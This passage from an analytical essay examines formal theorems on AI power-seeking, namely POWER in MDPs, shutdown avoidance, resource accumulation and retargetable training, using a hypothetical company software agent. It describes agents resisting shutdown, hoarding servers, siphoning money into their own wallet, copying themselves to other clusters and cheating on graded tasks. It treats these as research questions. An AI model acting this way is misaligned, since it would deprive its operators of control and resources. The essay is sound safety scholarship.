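- An agent that knows everything can pick the best of five, which is worth 0.83.

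Only the agent's knowledge changes across the three stages. The agent stays in the starting state, gains no resources, and has an ordinary POWER of 0.83 throughout.

What the agent knows also changes which action seeks POWER. At the second stage, going left gives the agent a choice of two terminal states it can find, and going right gives it one. At the third stage, the right side offers three and the left still offers two. An observer who computed POWER from a complete map would wrongly predict that the agent goes right at the second stage.

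A bounded agent can gain POWER by moving even when γ = 1. Suppose the company's software agent knows how to reach one permanent job, while an undocumented console leads to nine others. An employee opens the console for the agent, which then knows how to reach all nine jobs but can't go back. Its suboptimal POWER rises from 0.50 to 0.90. Ordinary POWER falls slightly, from 0.91 to 0.90, because an all-knowing agent could reach all ten jobs before the move and only nine after it. The derivation for γ = 1 assumed that an agent could carry out the best plan, but this agent couldn't because it didn't know about the console.

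Tarsney shows that free information never reduces the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) available to an agent, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. But an agent can lack a fact and still know how it would respond to learning it. If it knows that it can look something up, and how it would respond to each answer, it already has those strategies available before it looks. Looking is then a gain compared with refusing to look, but it adds no strategies to those the agent had before the choice.

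### What this means for money and compute

The software agent with the states Basic, Queue and Full gains wider permissions when it reaches Full, so its power rises in the everyday sense, but its POWER falls. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 0.9, POWER is about 0.66 in Basic, where the agent can still choose between staying and applying, and 0.50 in Full, which the agent can never leave.

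Real permissions usually let an agent keep doing everything it could do before, so one could object that the model is unfair. If the agent can always give permissions back and obtain them again, every state can reach every other. Turner proves that in such an MDP, POWER at γ = 1 is the same in every state. An agent with ten servers then has the same POWER as an agent with none, because the agent with none can go and get ten servers.

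An agent gains POWER from a resource only if getting it was previously slow, uncertain, or something the agent didn't know how to do. If getting a server takes a month, an impatient agent gains POWER by having it today. If the company might refuse the request, the agent gains POWER when the company approves it. If the agent didn't know how to get a server, it gains suboptimal POWER when it learns how. An agent that is patient, knows how to get the server, and is certain to get it whenever it wants gains no POWER by taking it.

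Tarsney gives money, energy and compute as examples of resources that might improve an agent's chances whatever its goals are. He proves that if everything achievable on one branch of a decision lies strictly inside what is achievable on a second, an agent with randomly generated goals takes the second with probability 1. He grants that fitting real resources to this condition takes a good deal of idealisation. But the result again compares two branches. Before choosing, the agent could already adopt any strategy that begins with taking the money, so taking it adds nothing to what the agent could bring about a moment earlier.

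This makes Turner and colleagues' conjecture about resources harder to interpret. Thorstad objects that they extend their results to resources "without extended argument". The derivation adds another difficulty, because the conjecture is about accumulation when γ is near 1, where POWER has the least room to rise at each step. If the conjecture is true, agents must accumulate servers, money or territory, and an increase in POWER can't explain why.

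An agent could still accumulate resources step by step, because it may need to acquire them to avoid losing options. Suppose the company offers the software agent one server a week for 52 weeks, and each offer expires at the end of its week. If the agent accepts every server, it can choose among nine permanent jobs at the end of the year, but if it misses even one, it is assigned a tenth job. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the best of the ten jobs is among those nine with probability 0.9, so an optimal agent will usually accept every server.

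The agent's holdings rise from 0 to 52 servers in equal weekly steps, as in the forecast. Its POWER stays at 0.91 for 51 weeks, because it can still turn down a later offer and take the tenth job, and then falls to 0.90 when it accepts the last server. The holdings grow gradually because of the company's schedule of offers. If the company offered all 52 servers on the first day and withdrew the offer that evening, the agent would take them all at once, with the same reward function.

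## Whether single choices add up to a run of power-seeking choices

Turner and colleagues caution that Theorem 6.13 describes where patient agents tend to end up, not how they get there. At γ = 1, all routes to the same end point are equally good.

If the software agent wants a permanent job that requires ten servers, it could collect one server a week, get all ten on the first day, or spend a thousand weeks on unrelated tasks first. The weekly forecast is that it will take the first route, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that route over the others.

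The theorem does apply to the next action when two actions lead to separate sets of end points. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. But even if the agent's year consists of fifty such forks, applying the theorem at each one does not establish that the agent takes the larger option all fifty times.

A footnote in their paper explains why this doesn't follow. In the eight-state environment, L1 has more POWER than Off for most reward distributions, and R1 has more than L1 for most, but these need not be the same distributions. In one orbit, for example, each distribution puts a reward of 1 in a single state. L1 has more POWER than Off only if the reward is in L1 or L2, and R1 has more than L1 only if it is in R1 or R2, so no distribution in the orbit satisfies both. Each comparison still holds for "most" of the orbit, because L1 has more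 POWER than Off in two distributions and less in one, while R1 has more than L1 in two and less in two, and a tie counts as "most".

### Ten places to stop

In one example, an agent moves along a chain with nine forks and ten terminal states. At fork k, it can stop at terminal state k or go on. Going on at the ninth fork leads to terminal state 10. The rewards are independent uniform draws, and γ = 1.

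An optimal agent goes to the terminal state with the highest reward. It passes the first fork with probability 9/10, since it stops there only if terminal state 1 is the best. It passes five forks only if the best terminal state is among the last five, and eight only if it is among the last two.

| Forks passed | Terminal states left | Chance of getting this far | POWER | Chance of passing the next fork |
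|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10/11 | 9/10 |
| 1 | 9 | 9/10 | 9/10 | 8/9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5/10 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| 8 | 2 | 2/10 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 1 | 1/10 | 1/2 | none left |

Agents strongly tend to continue at each early fork, but half have stopped by the fifth. POWER falls as they continue, as it must for a patient agent when each action has only one possible outcome.

We can also apply Theorem 6.13 to the whole run. The first six terminal states contain a copy of the last four, so for most reward functions the agent stops at one of the first six forks. If we apply the theorem to the sixth fork alone, we find that an agent at that fork goes on for most reward functions. Both results are correct because the first compares six terminal states with four, while the second compares one with four.

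The agent continues because the state it wants is probably ahead, and it stops once it gets there. This is a special case of a rule Tarsney uses for decision trees, where the agent takes the branch whose available lotteries include the best one. When many options lie ahead, the best one is probably among them, but the agent wants only that one.

A run of past choices doesn't help us predict the next one either, if rewards are independent. When an agent has passed five forks, we know that its favourite is among the last five terminal states, but we know nothing about which of the five it is. It therefore passes the sixth fork with probability 4/5, whatever we saw it do before. Five acquisitions would be evidence that the agent wants a sixth only if we assumed that its rewards are related, for example because some agents value servers in general.

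### Where each refusal leads

In the previous section, the company offered its agent one server a week for 52 weeks, and an optimal agent had a 0.9 probability of accepting all of them. Although that run is far longer than the chain, it is far more likely, because the two cases differ in where the agent ends up when it refuses.

In a smaller case, the agent faces two choices in a row. Each refusal leads to its own end point, and accepting both times leads to one of two others, so there are four in all. The agent accepts the first time with probability 3/4 and, having done so, accepts the second time with probability 2/3. It therefore accepts both times with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

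If both refusals instead lead to the same shutdown state, there are three end points. An agent that wants to shut down loses nothing by accepting the first time, because it can still shut down at the second choice. Only the second choice distinguishes it from the other agents, so the run has probability 2/3. Adding a hundred more choices in front, each with the same shutdown state as the alternative, would leave the probability at 2/3.

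In general, suppose that m end points lie beyond the last choice and that refusals lead to j different end points, none of them among the m. If γ = 1 and the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the agent's favourite lies beyond the last choice with probability

m/(m + j).

The formula depends on how many different end points the agent gives up by accepting every time, not on the number of choices. To extend the theorems from one choice to a run, we therefore need to know how the sets of end points overlap, as well as how large they are.

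In the company's case m is 9, because nine jobs are open to an agent that accepts every server. Every refusal leads to the same tenth job, so j is 1 and the run has probability 9/10. If refusing led to a different permanent job each week, j would be 52 and the probability would be 9/61, or about 0.15. The agent would still accept the first server with probability 60/61 and, if it reached the last offer, would accept that with probability 9/10. The odds of accepting would be at least nine to one at every offer, but about 85 agents in 100 would refuse at some point.

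The formula supports forecasts about shutdown more strongly than forecasts about resources. An agent that avoids shutdown every week gives up the same thing each time, but one that collects servers may pass up a different opportunity each time.

But the advantage depends on how the modeller represents shutdown. If the model has a separate shutdown state for each week, the 52 refusals lead to 52 different states, and the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.15, even though the company and the agent are unchanged.

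The figures also depend on γ being exactly 1. If γ is just below 1, the rewards an agent gets before shutdown also matter, even if it prefers to end in shutdown. It delays shutdown if the states along the way have higher rewards than shutdown, and shuts down at once if they have lower rewards. An agent that delays might accept 51 servers before shutting down, and its record for most of the year would look like that of an agent that never intended to shut down.

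### When the larger set is a detour

So far, accepting and refusing have mostly led to different end points. When two actions can reach some of the same end points, being able to reach more of them doesn't make an action more likely to be optimal, even for a single choice.

This explains the example from Turner and colleagues in which the action with more POWER is optimal less often. A small environment reproduces their numbers. From Start, the agent can go to a Depot or to a Junction. The Junction leads to two terminal states. At the Depot, the agent can stay permanently or move on to the Junction, so the Depot gives access to three end points and the Junction to two of them. With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, POWER is 3/4 at the Depot and 2/3 at the Junction.

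Staying at the Depot is optimal if the Depot has the highest reward of the three states, which happens one time in three. Otherwise, the agent does best by ending in one of the two terminal states. Going through the Depot would get it there a step later and give it the Depot's lower reward in the meantime, so it goes straight to the Junction. Going to the Depot, the action that leads to more POWER, is therefore optimal with probability 1/3, and going straight to the Junction is optimal with probability 2/3.

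With nine terminal states beyond the Junction, POWER is slightly higher at the Depot (10/11) than at the Junction (9/10), but going to the Depot is optimal only one time in ten. Turner and colleagues discuss this kind of case in an appendix titled "Seeking POWER can be a detour".

If we predicted that an agent moves to the state with the most POWER at each step, we would predict that it goes to the Depot every time. If its year contained several such places, we would predict a detour at each, but most optimal agents would take none of them.

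The theorems require that the two sets of options be disjoint and that a permutation map the smaller set into the larger, so it is wrong to summarise them as "more options after an action make it optimal for most reward functions".

The second condition is hard to meet when actions have random outcomes. Suppose the company approves the agent's request for wider permissions with probability 0.7 and shuts the agent down otherwise. Approval gives the agent access to nine permanent jobs, while an agent that doesn't apply stays in Basic. Whichever job the agent would take, applying gives it a 0.7 chance of that job and a 0.3 chance of Off. No permutation of states can turn the certainty of Basic into such a mixture, so Theorem 6.13 doesn't apply in either direction.

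The tendency itself may still hold. If rewards are uniformly distributed, an optimal agent applies with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. But this calculation assumes a uniform distribution, an assumption the theorems were meant to avoid. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can make their similarity requirement hard to satisfy, and a year of requests that the company may or may not approve contains many such events.

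### Random desires in a decision tree

*Instrumental Divergence*, by Gallow, approaches the question without MDPs. He imagines an ideally rational agent whose desires are unknown. He assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, representing how well it satisfies the agent, and treats these numbers as independent random draws from distributions symmetric around the same mean. He then looks for choices that the agent makes with a probability higher than 1/n when it has n options. He calls this a bias, even if the probability is only slightly higher than 1/n.

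In a single decision between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more acts and normally distributed desires, the agent is more likely to prefer acts that leave less to chance. An act that might lead to many outcomes has an expected value that averages over them, so it is rarely the best or worst act available. In Gallow's example with three acts, the probabilities that the agent prefers each act are 38, 33 and 29 per cent, compared with 33 each if there were no bias.

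He also proves that when the outcomes record which act the agent chose, the agent chooses any given one of n acts with probability at least 1/2^(n−1). This minimum is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four.

Gallow distinguishes two kinds of agent for decisions in several stages. A resolute agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent works backwards, predicts what it will choose at each later stage, and takes those predictions as given.

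Sophisticated and resolute agents can behave differently. In one of Gallow's examples, a reliable predictor has already given an agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would later hand one back. Before making that choice, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. Gallow assumes the agent chooses whichever act it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. A sophisticated agent expects that if it learned the prediction, it would keep the last paperclip, and that the predictor would then have given it nothing. So it gives up the 90, later hands back one, and ends up with 9. A resolute agent keeps the 90, hands back one as planned, and ends up with 99. This difficulty doesn't arise for an optimal policy in an MDP, because planning ahead and working backwards give it the same value.

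Both kinds of agent lean towards choices that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, a game offers one prize a day, and the agent can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, this is the chain with ten terminal states. A resolute agent has ten plans, only one of which takes the first prize, so it waits on the first day with probability 9/10. A sophisticated agent compares the first prize with the best of the other nine, so it also waits with probability 9/10. Gallow sees no reason to expect the two kinds of agent to lean equally strongly in general. His conclusion concerns the first day, and by the end of the fifth day half of the agents have taken a prize.

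He also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose the agent can either keep its present desires and choose between a and b, or change its desires so that it is certain to choose a. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever of two outcomes it prefers, while changing them leads to a third outcome, in which it chooses a with different desires. If the agent's values for the three outcomes are independent draws from one normal distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3. This matters for a long run of choices because the calculations for the chain assume one reward function throughout.

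### Why Gallow doesn't call this power-seeking

Gallow accepts these biases but denies that they amount to seeking power or survival. His clearest example is a game of Russian roulette. At each stage the agent can play or take a safe option. The safe option keeps it alive and ends the game, while playing carries a one in six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing may lead to many more choices and the safe option leads to none, so a resolute agent with random desires is much more likely to play. An agent that plays five times survives with probability (5/6)^5, or about 0.40.

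An agent may therefore be biased towards choices that allow more choices without being biased towards choices that guarantee them. This weakens the weekly forecast. Forecasting an agent that takes risks to keep its options open may be attractive over a week, but over a year the risks also accumulate.

Gallow also replies that an act can be more likely than it would be if all the options were equally likely, and still be improbable. For example, people who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. He adds that a plan to get rid of people may leave a lot to chance, because it depends on how people respond.

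The size argument is weaker when many plans begin in the same way. A commenter on an online draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that Gallow's result for pairs compares one complete plan with another. For example, an agent might have a million steps in which it can make small changes to the world, or first improve its technology and then make changes ten times as large. A particular plan that starts with the improvement may be no more likely to be preferred than a particular plan without it, but nearly all optimal plans could still start with the improvement.

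In reply to an earlier version of the objection, Gallow had said that two biases compete. One favours an early gain in power because more plans follow from it, while the other counts against it because those plans may be less predictable. He said he had no idea which would be stronger in the commenter's example. The commenter then proposed removing both biases by making every outcome certain and keeping the number of actions the same with or without the improvement.

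The objection seems right about the first step, because a result about pairs of complete plans can't rule out that most of the best plans share a first step. But the example supports one early acquisition followed by 999,999 steps of using it, and the weekly forecast holds only if the best plans keep sharing steps after the first.

### Repeating and multiplying

The usual mistake is to apply a result about one choice to a whole run of choices. If 90 per cent of goals favour accepting a server in any given week, someone might conclude that 90 per cent of agents will still be accepting servers at the end of the year. A more careful person might multiply 0.9 by itself for each of the 52 weeks, which gives about 0.004 and suggests that almost no agent accepts every server.

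Either answer can be badly wrong. If the same tenth of goals favours refusing every week, 90 per cent of agents accept every time, and multiplying the weekly shares gives a figure that is too low by a factor of more than 200. If a different tenth favours refusing each week, no agent accepts in all of the first ten weeks, but repeating the weekly share still gives 90 per cent. Without further information, the share of goals that favours accepting in all of k weeks can be anything from 1 − k/10 (or zero, if that is negative) to 9/10.

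The theorems start from a weaker premise than 90 per cent, because "most" in them can mean only half of an orbit. If two choices each occur for half of an orbit's members, there may be no member for which both occur.

In the chain, the probability of passing several forks is the product of the fractions at each fork, provided each fraction counts only the terminal states still available. For five forks, this gives 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 1/2. Using 9/10 at every fork gives probabilities that are too high: 0.59 instead of 0.5 for five forks, and 0.43 instead of 0.2 for eight.

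Even if most goals favour accepting in any given week, it doesn't follow that most goals favour accepting in every week, because the goals that favour refusing can differ from week to week. One way to check this for the company's agent is to write down, for each of the 52 weeks, where it would end up if it refused that week, and then count how many of those places are different.

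## What remains when the agent is trained and not optimal

The odds for the company's agent at its 52 offers depended on the assumption that it always finds the best policy for its rewards. A trained agent has whatever policy the learning process produced, which may be clumsy or inconsistent. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that much of the argument still holds when optimality is replaced with retargetability, a weaker property that many decision-makers have even when they are far from optimal.

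### Redirecting a decision by swapping numbers

Turner and Tadepalli return to Pac-Man and reduce the game to three outcomes. The player dies at once to a nearby ghost, reaches a cherry or reaches an apple. Each outcome has a utility, and the player goes for the highest. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0:

| Row | Ghost | Cherry | Apple | The player gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
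| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |

The player dies in rows 1 and 4, where death is the best outcome. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's turns row 1 into row 2, and swapping it with the apple's turns row 1 into row 3. The same two swaps turn row 4 into rows 5 and 6. Each row in which the player dies is therefore matched with two rows in which the player survives, and no survival row is matched twice.

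The count doesn't depend on the player being good at getting what it wants. A player that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility also dies in two of the six rows. Another player ignores utilities, takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting, and dies only if the number is 1. It survives on the other five settings, and swapping 1 with any of them saves it. The exception among Turner and Tadepalli's examples is a player that goes to the ghost whatever its setting. No swap can redirect it, so the argument doesn't apply.

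In the general definition, p(A | θ) is the probability that a decision-maker with parameter θ brings about an outcome in the set A. The parameter can be a utility function, a reward function or any other setting whose entries one can permute. A parameter favours B over A if p(B | θ) > p(A | θ), so a slight lean counts as much as certainty. The decision-maker is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, there are n permutations that meet three conditions for every member that favours A:

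1. Each permutation turns the member into a parameter that favours B.
2. The new parameter is still one that the model allows.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different members.

Theorem 3.6 then states that every orbit has at least n times as many members favouring B as favouring A. To see why, suppose k members of an orbit favour A. Each of the n permutations turns them into k distinct members that favour B, and the third condition keeps these n batches from overlapping, so at least nk members favour B. In the Pac-Man table, k and n are both 2. If some members favour neither set, B's guaranteed share of n/(n + 1) applies only to the rest.

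Turner and Tadepalli prove that this result holds for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the outcomes, provided that B contains n copies of A. But the theorem is still a count of permutations, so Thorstad's objection that a designer doesn't pick among them at random applies.

### Training as the decision-maker

For a trained agent, θ can be the reward function that its developers used in training. Training on θ produces a policy, with some randomness, and the policy produces a trajectory. Retargetability is a property of the training process rather than of the resulting policy, which may or may not seek power.

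Turner and Tadepalli use examples from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game. In the simplest one, a learner has five possible first actions. It tries them over a fixed number of trials, sometimes at random, and then chooses the one with the highest estimated reward. With few trials, it may never try the best action, so it isn't optimal. Its training is still 4-fold retargetable from "down" to the other four actions, so at least four times as many reward settings favour one of those four as favour "down".

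Whether most settings favour going down the ladder first depends on what the rewards are attached to. Suppose the player dies unless it goes down. If each first action has its own reward, most settings favour some other action, and the player dies. If the rewards are attached to the states that the player visits later, most settings favour going down, because that is the only way to reach most of those states. Both results are correct, because the first comes from permuting rewards among actions and the second from permuting them among states.

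Learning ability matters as well. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, isn't good enough at exploring to leave the first room of the game, whichever items its trainers reward. Since no reward function gets it out, no permutation can. A better algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms and find a sword there, while the first room contains only a key. If this algorithm stays for the key because the key has a higher reward, swapping the two rewards sends it out for the sword. (An agent that fully maximised positive rewards would fetch both, so the swap matters only for a learner that falls short of that.)

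Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that trained agents will tend to seek power in the real world once the algorithms are good enough. They expect this change to happen over successive generations of algorithms, rather than week by week during deployment.

Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that the tendencies appear before learning has finished. Value iteration, for example, approaches an optimal policy by improving its estimates over many rounds. They expect that if most parameters favour B in the limit, then under mild conditions most will also favour B from some round onward. This is plausible for a single finite orbit, since every strict preference in the limit must appear after finitely many rounds. The difficulty is that parameters that favour neither set in the limit could favour either one before then.

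### What a proof of gradual accumulation would need

Theorem 3.6 could in principle compare trajectories in which the agent seizes power suddenly (set A) with those in which it gains power gradually (set B), because A and B can contain whole trajectories. A proof that training tends to favour gradual gains would need a permutation that maps every parameter for which training favours a sudden seizure to one for which it favours gradual gains.

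The argument would also have to show that no permutation turns every parameter that favours the gradual climb into one that favours a grab. If one did, the two kinds of parameter would be equally common in every orbit, and the theorem would predict nothing. Two suitable permutations from parameters that favour a grab to ones that favour the climb would rule this out, except in orbits where no member favours either.

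Whether such permutations exist depends on how we define "gradual" and on what the rewards are assigned to. Suppose the company's agent will take exactly ten servers over ten weeks, in any weekly amounts. There are 92,378 ways to do this. In ten of them it takes all ten servers in a single week, and in one it takes exactly one server every week. If each complete trajectory has its own reward, all the rewards differ, and we can permute them freely, then taking all the servers in a single week is optimal ten times as often as taking one every week.

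But we could also call a climb gradual if the agent never takes more than two servers in a week. There are 8,953 trajectories of this kind, so under this definition a gradual climb is best about 895 times as often as a grab, even though the agent and the servers are the same.

Rewards for complete trajectories also differ from the rewards in an MDP, which depend on states and add up over time. Suppose instead that each week's reward depends only on how many servers the agent holds, that the agent never gives any back, and that it must hold ten in the last week. If every number of servers has a different reward, the best plan is to hold the number with the highest reward for the first nine weeks and then take the rest. The agent takes all ten in a single grab if that number is 0 or 10, and in two jumps otherwise.

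In this model, climbing by one or two servers a week is never optimal under any permutation of the rewards, because permuting them changes only how many servers the agent jumps to. The required permutation therefore doesn't exist for an optimal agent.

The rest of the *Montezuma's Revenge* analysis doesn't supply the missing proof. Its main result concerns whether the player leaves the first room, and the reward depends only on what is on the screen at step 1,000. A player that leaves can reach many more screens, because its items, score and location can vary more. Suppose L screens require leaving and S don't. For a player that maximises reward, at least n times as many reward functions favour leaving as favour staying, where n is L/S rounded down.

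A player that picks up the key at step 50 and one that picks it up at step 950 can end on the same screen. Both players then get the same reward under every reward function, so no swap can favour picking up the key earlier or later.

### Counting only goals that fit the training

Designers use training to make some goals more likely than others, and a count over all permutations ignores this. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only training-compatible goals, which are the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. The paper assumes that the agent learns one of these goals, which may differ from the reward function its trainers used.

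One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the trainers reward an agent for reaching a coin that is always at the end of the level. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end of the level are both training-compatible, because either one leads to the reward during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others keep it running. Shutting down leads to a terminal state that the agent never visited in training. In their model, the agent gets the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to a recurrent state and collect that state's reward many times.

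Let V be the expected number of visits to a recurrent state, with later visits discounted. If the agent reaches the state in k steps and then stays, V = γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ). The proof requires V > 1. This holds for states up to 22 steps away at γ = 0.9 and up to 459 at γ = 0.99.

1. Suppose shutting down is optimal. Its reward must then be at least V times the recurrent state's reward, or the agent would do better by going to the recurrent state.
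2. Since V > 1, shutdown has the higher reward of the two. (This requires that they are not both zero.)
3. Swap the two rewards. The recurrent state now has the higher reward, and the agent can collect it repeatedly, so shutting down is no longer optimal.
4. The agent visited neither state in training, so the swap changes none of the rewards it received there. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new reward function is still training-compatible.

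Each recurrent state with V > 1 provides a different swap. If there are n such states, Theorem 3.6 implies that, ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This lower bound is 80% for n = 4 but only 50% for n = 1.

For example, suppose the company's agent can shut down or move directly to one of four permanent jobs. The reward for shutdown is 50, and the rewards for the jobs are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The agent collects a job's reward repeatedly, so at γ = 0.9 each job is worth ten times its reward. The best job is worth 40, which is less than the 50 for shutdown, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the 50 with any job's reward, that job is worth 500 and the agent takes it. Shutdown is therefore best in exactly one fifth of the ways to arrange the five rewards.

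If we replace the 50 with a 5, the agent never shuts down, however we arrange the rewards. If the rewards are independent uniform draws, shutdown is best only once in 50,000 draws. So the true share can be far higher than the 80% minimum. Much of the difference comes from giving the reward for shutdown only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent stays in Off and collects that state's reward forever, and with the same uniform draws, shutdown would be best one time in five.

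### The assumptions and the abrupt shift

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like future work to relax:

- The agent learns a goal in training. The proof doesn't cover an agent that only has a collection of habits.
- Training selects the goal at random from the training-compatible ones. In CoinRun, both goals fit the data, but this doesn't mean that a learning process is equally likely to arrive at either.
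- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative. If a job has a reward of −1 and shutdown has −2, the agent prefers to incur −2 once, and it still shuts down after we swap the two.
- The discount rate is high enough for V to exceed 1.
- The agent can't reach any training state from the new state.

The last assumption matters most for the weekly forecast. CoinRun satisfies it because the levels with a moved coin are separate from the training levels. But when the company's agent gets permission to write to a database, it can still read the same files and answer the same kinds of request that it handled in training, and each week's situation largely overlaps with the last.

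The theorem therefore covers an agent that the company moves overnight into surroundings from which it can never get back to anything familiar, not one that drifts slowly away from its training. It addresses only the choice of whether to shut down, and doesn't predict what an agent that keeps running will acquire.

The proof might extend to some cases in which the agent can return to the training states, since swapping the rewards of two new states would still leave the training rewards unchanged. A more serious problem arises if the agent could have reached the new states during training and chose not to. Raising the reward of one of those states might make the action it rejected better than the one it took, and the swapped reward function would then no longer be training-compatible. The fourth step of the proof therefore seems to require that the agent couldn't have reached the new states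 from the training states either.

This also affects the forecast, because the company's agent may well have had chances to take extra servers in training. If it did not take them, that is some evidence about its goals. Swaps that leave out this evidence would overstate how many compatible goals favour taking servers later.

### Turner's change of mind

Turner has come to doubt that optimal policies were the right place to start. When he was developing the theorems, a critic argued that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, because in anything like the real world they would be impossibly complex, more like a cheat sheet than a skill. Turner replied that optimal behaviour was a simpler problem worth solving first. He later wrote that the critic had been right, and that his own work was much less useful because he hadn't listened.

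His reason is that reward shapes a policy without necessarily becoming its goal. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli explain that reward changes the network during training, which affects how the agent behaves in new situations. Training doesn't ensure that the agent will try to get reward, especially in situations unlike those it was trained in. Rewarding the company's agent for closing support tickets makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did before closing them. Closing tickets might become the agent's goal, or the agent might just learn routines that usually close them.

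Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about an agent that plans with its own utility function over outcomes as the agent represents them. Before applying the theorems to a trained agent, one would need evidence that it plans this way. The Dreamland example suggests that the count would also depend on which outcomes the agent treats as different.

The agent's utility function is also distinct from the reward function that its developers can change. Turner and Tadepalli suggest, in what they call speculation, that different rewards would train different internal goals into the agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If this is wrong, permuting the rewards used in training needn't permute the agent's goals, and the theorem about one doesn't apply to the other.

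### Habits that training reinforces

Turner has also proposed another way trained agents could become acquisitive, which doesn't depend on a long-term goal or on counting options. People train agents to complete tasks reliably. Many tasks are easier with more access, money or compute, so a successful agent will often have acquired some of these. Training that reinforces its success also reinforces the acquiring. After enough tasks, the agent may acquire things for itself even when the task doesn't call for it.

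He compares this to sycophancy in chatbots. Flattering answers tend to please the people who rate them, so training on those ratings may reinforce flattery along with helpfulness.

In Turner's made-up illustration, an agent reserves extra compute "just in case" and buys slightly more than it needs. When it makes money for its user, it moves a little into its own wallet. Apart from the wallet transfers, no single decision is obviously an attempt to gain power. This example is closer to the weekly forecast than anything in the theorems is, because the agent acquires a little at a time without planning to control the company. But Turner also describes a stronger version, in which the agent takes one large step by copying itself to another computing cluster in case something happens to the original.

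The doubtful step is from an agent acquiring things for its task to acquiring them for itself. Turner points out that both motives lead to the same actions in training, so feedback could reinforce either. This explains why the selfish motive might survive training, but doesn't show that it is more likely than the other. He loosely predicts from this argument that agents will be easier to steer toward seeking power than toward other goals, and that they will seek power outside the situations they trained in, but not as part of a larger plan.

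Even a strong habit doesn't determine how an agent's holdings change over time. If the company's agent reserves one spare server for each of 50 tasks and keeps them all, it ends up with 50. If each reservation expires with its task, the agent never has more than one. An agent with a habit of taking whatever is available takes 500 servers at once if it comes across an unlocked account that has them.

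It is also unclear how far such habits spread. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts two experiments. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became malicious in unrelated conversations. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. It cheated on other graded tasks too, but it was no worse than the regular model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

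If acquisitive habits behave like the cheating, they will appear mainly where deployment resembles training. That may do little to limit them in the company's agent, because its developers would probably train it on office tasks with the same kinds of permissions, budgets and automatic checks that it would encounter every day at work.

### How a trait spreads during training

A habit grows in training only if it correlates with success, but it doesn't have to cause that success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which the reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. A second trait correlated with that quality but did not affect the reward. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait that no action displayed could not spread.

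The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes this process. Suppose the company's agent requests a spare permission in 20% of its training attempts. These attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others succeed 50% of the time. If one simplified training step reweights attempts in proportion to their success, the share with a spare request becomes

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.12 / 0.52, or about 23%.

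The Price equation divides the covariance between the trait and success (0.016) by the average success rate (0.52), which gives the same increase of about 3 percentage points. If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches 61% after ten steps and 91% after twenty. The spare permissions may have contributed nothing to success, since the more competent attempts might have been the ones that included requests for them.

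This curve rises gradually during training. If the developers stop training after ten steps and deploy the agent, it requests a spare permission in about 61% of similar tasks in both its first week and its fiftieth.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common in real training runs. The researchers tested it across several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. Similar measurements of how often an agent acquires things at each stage of training could test Turner's argument about habits, which so far rests on a plausible story about what training reinforces.

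How common a trait is after training also depends on how common it was before. Redwood Research compares training to Bayesian updating, with the initial probability of a pattern of thought as the prior. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that varied training can overcome a low prior. In the model, reasoning about reward competes with behaviours that earn high reward without it. The rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more diverse the training has to be for it to dominate, and the boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

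Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* applies similar reasoning to an agent that seeks reward only while this serves a long-term goal. Such an agent needs extra reasoning about when to stop seeking reward. If the agent never uses that reasoning during training, it might degrade, leaving an agent that simply seeks reward. This is some reason to doubt that training would produce an agent that cooperates until it can seize control, although the argument depends on the extra reasoning going unused.

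### Reward-seeking across a training run

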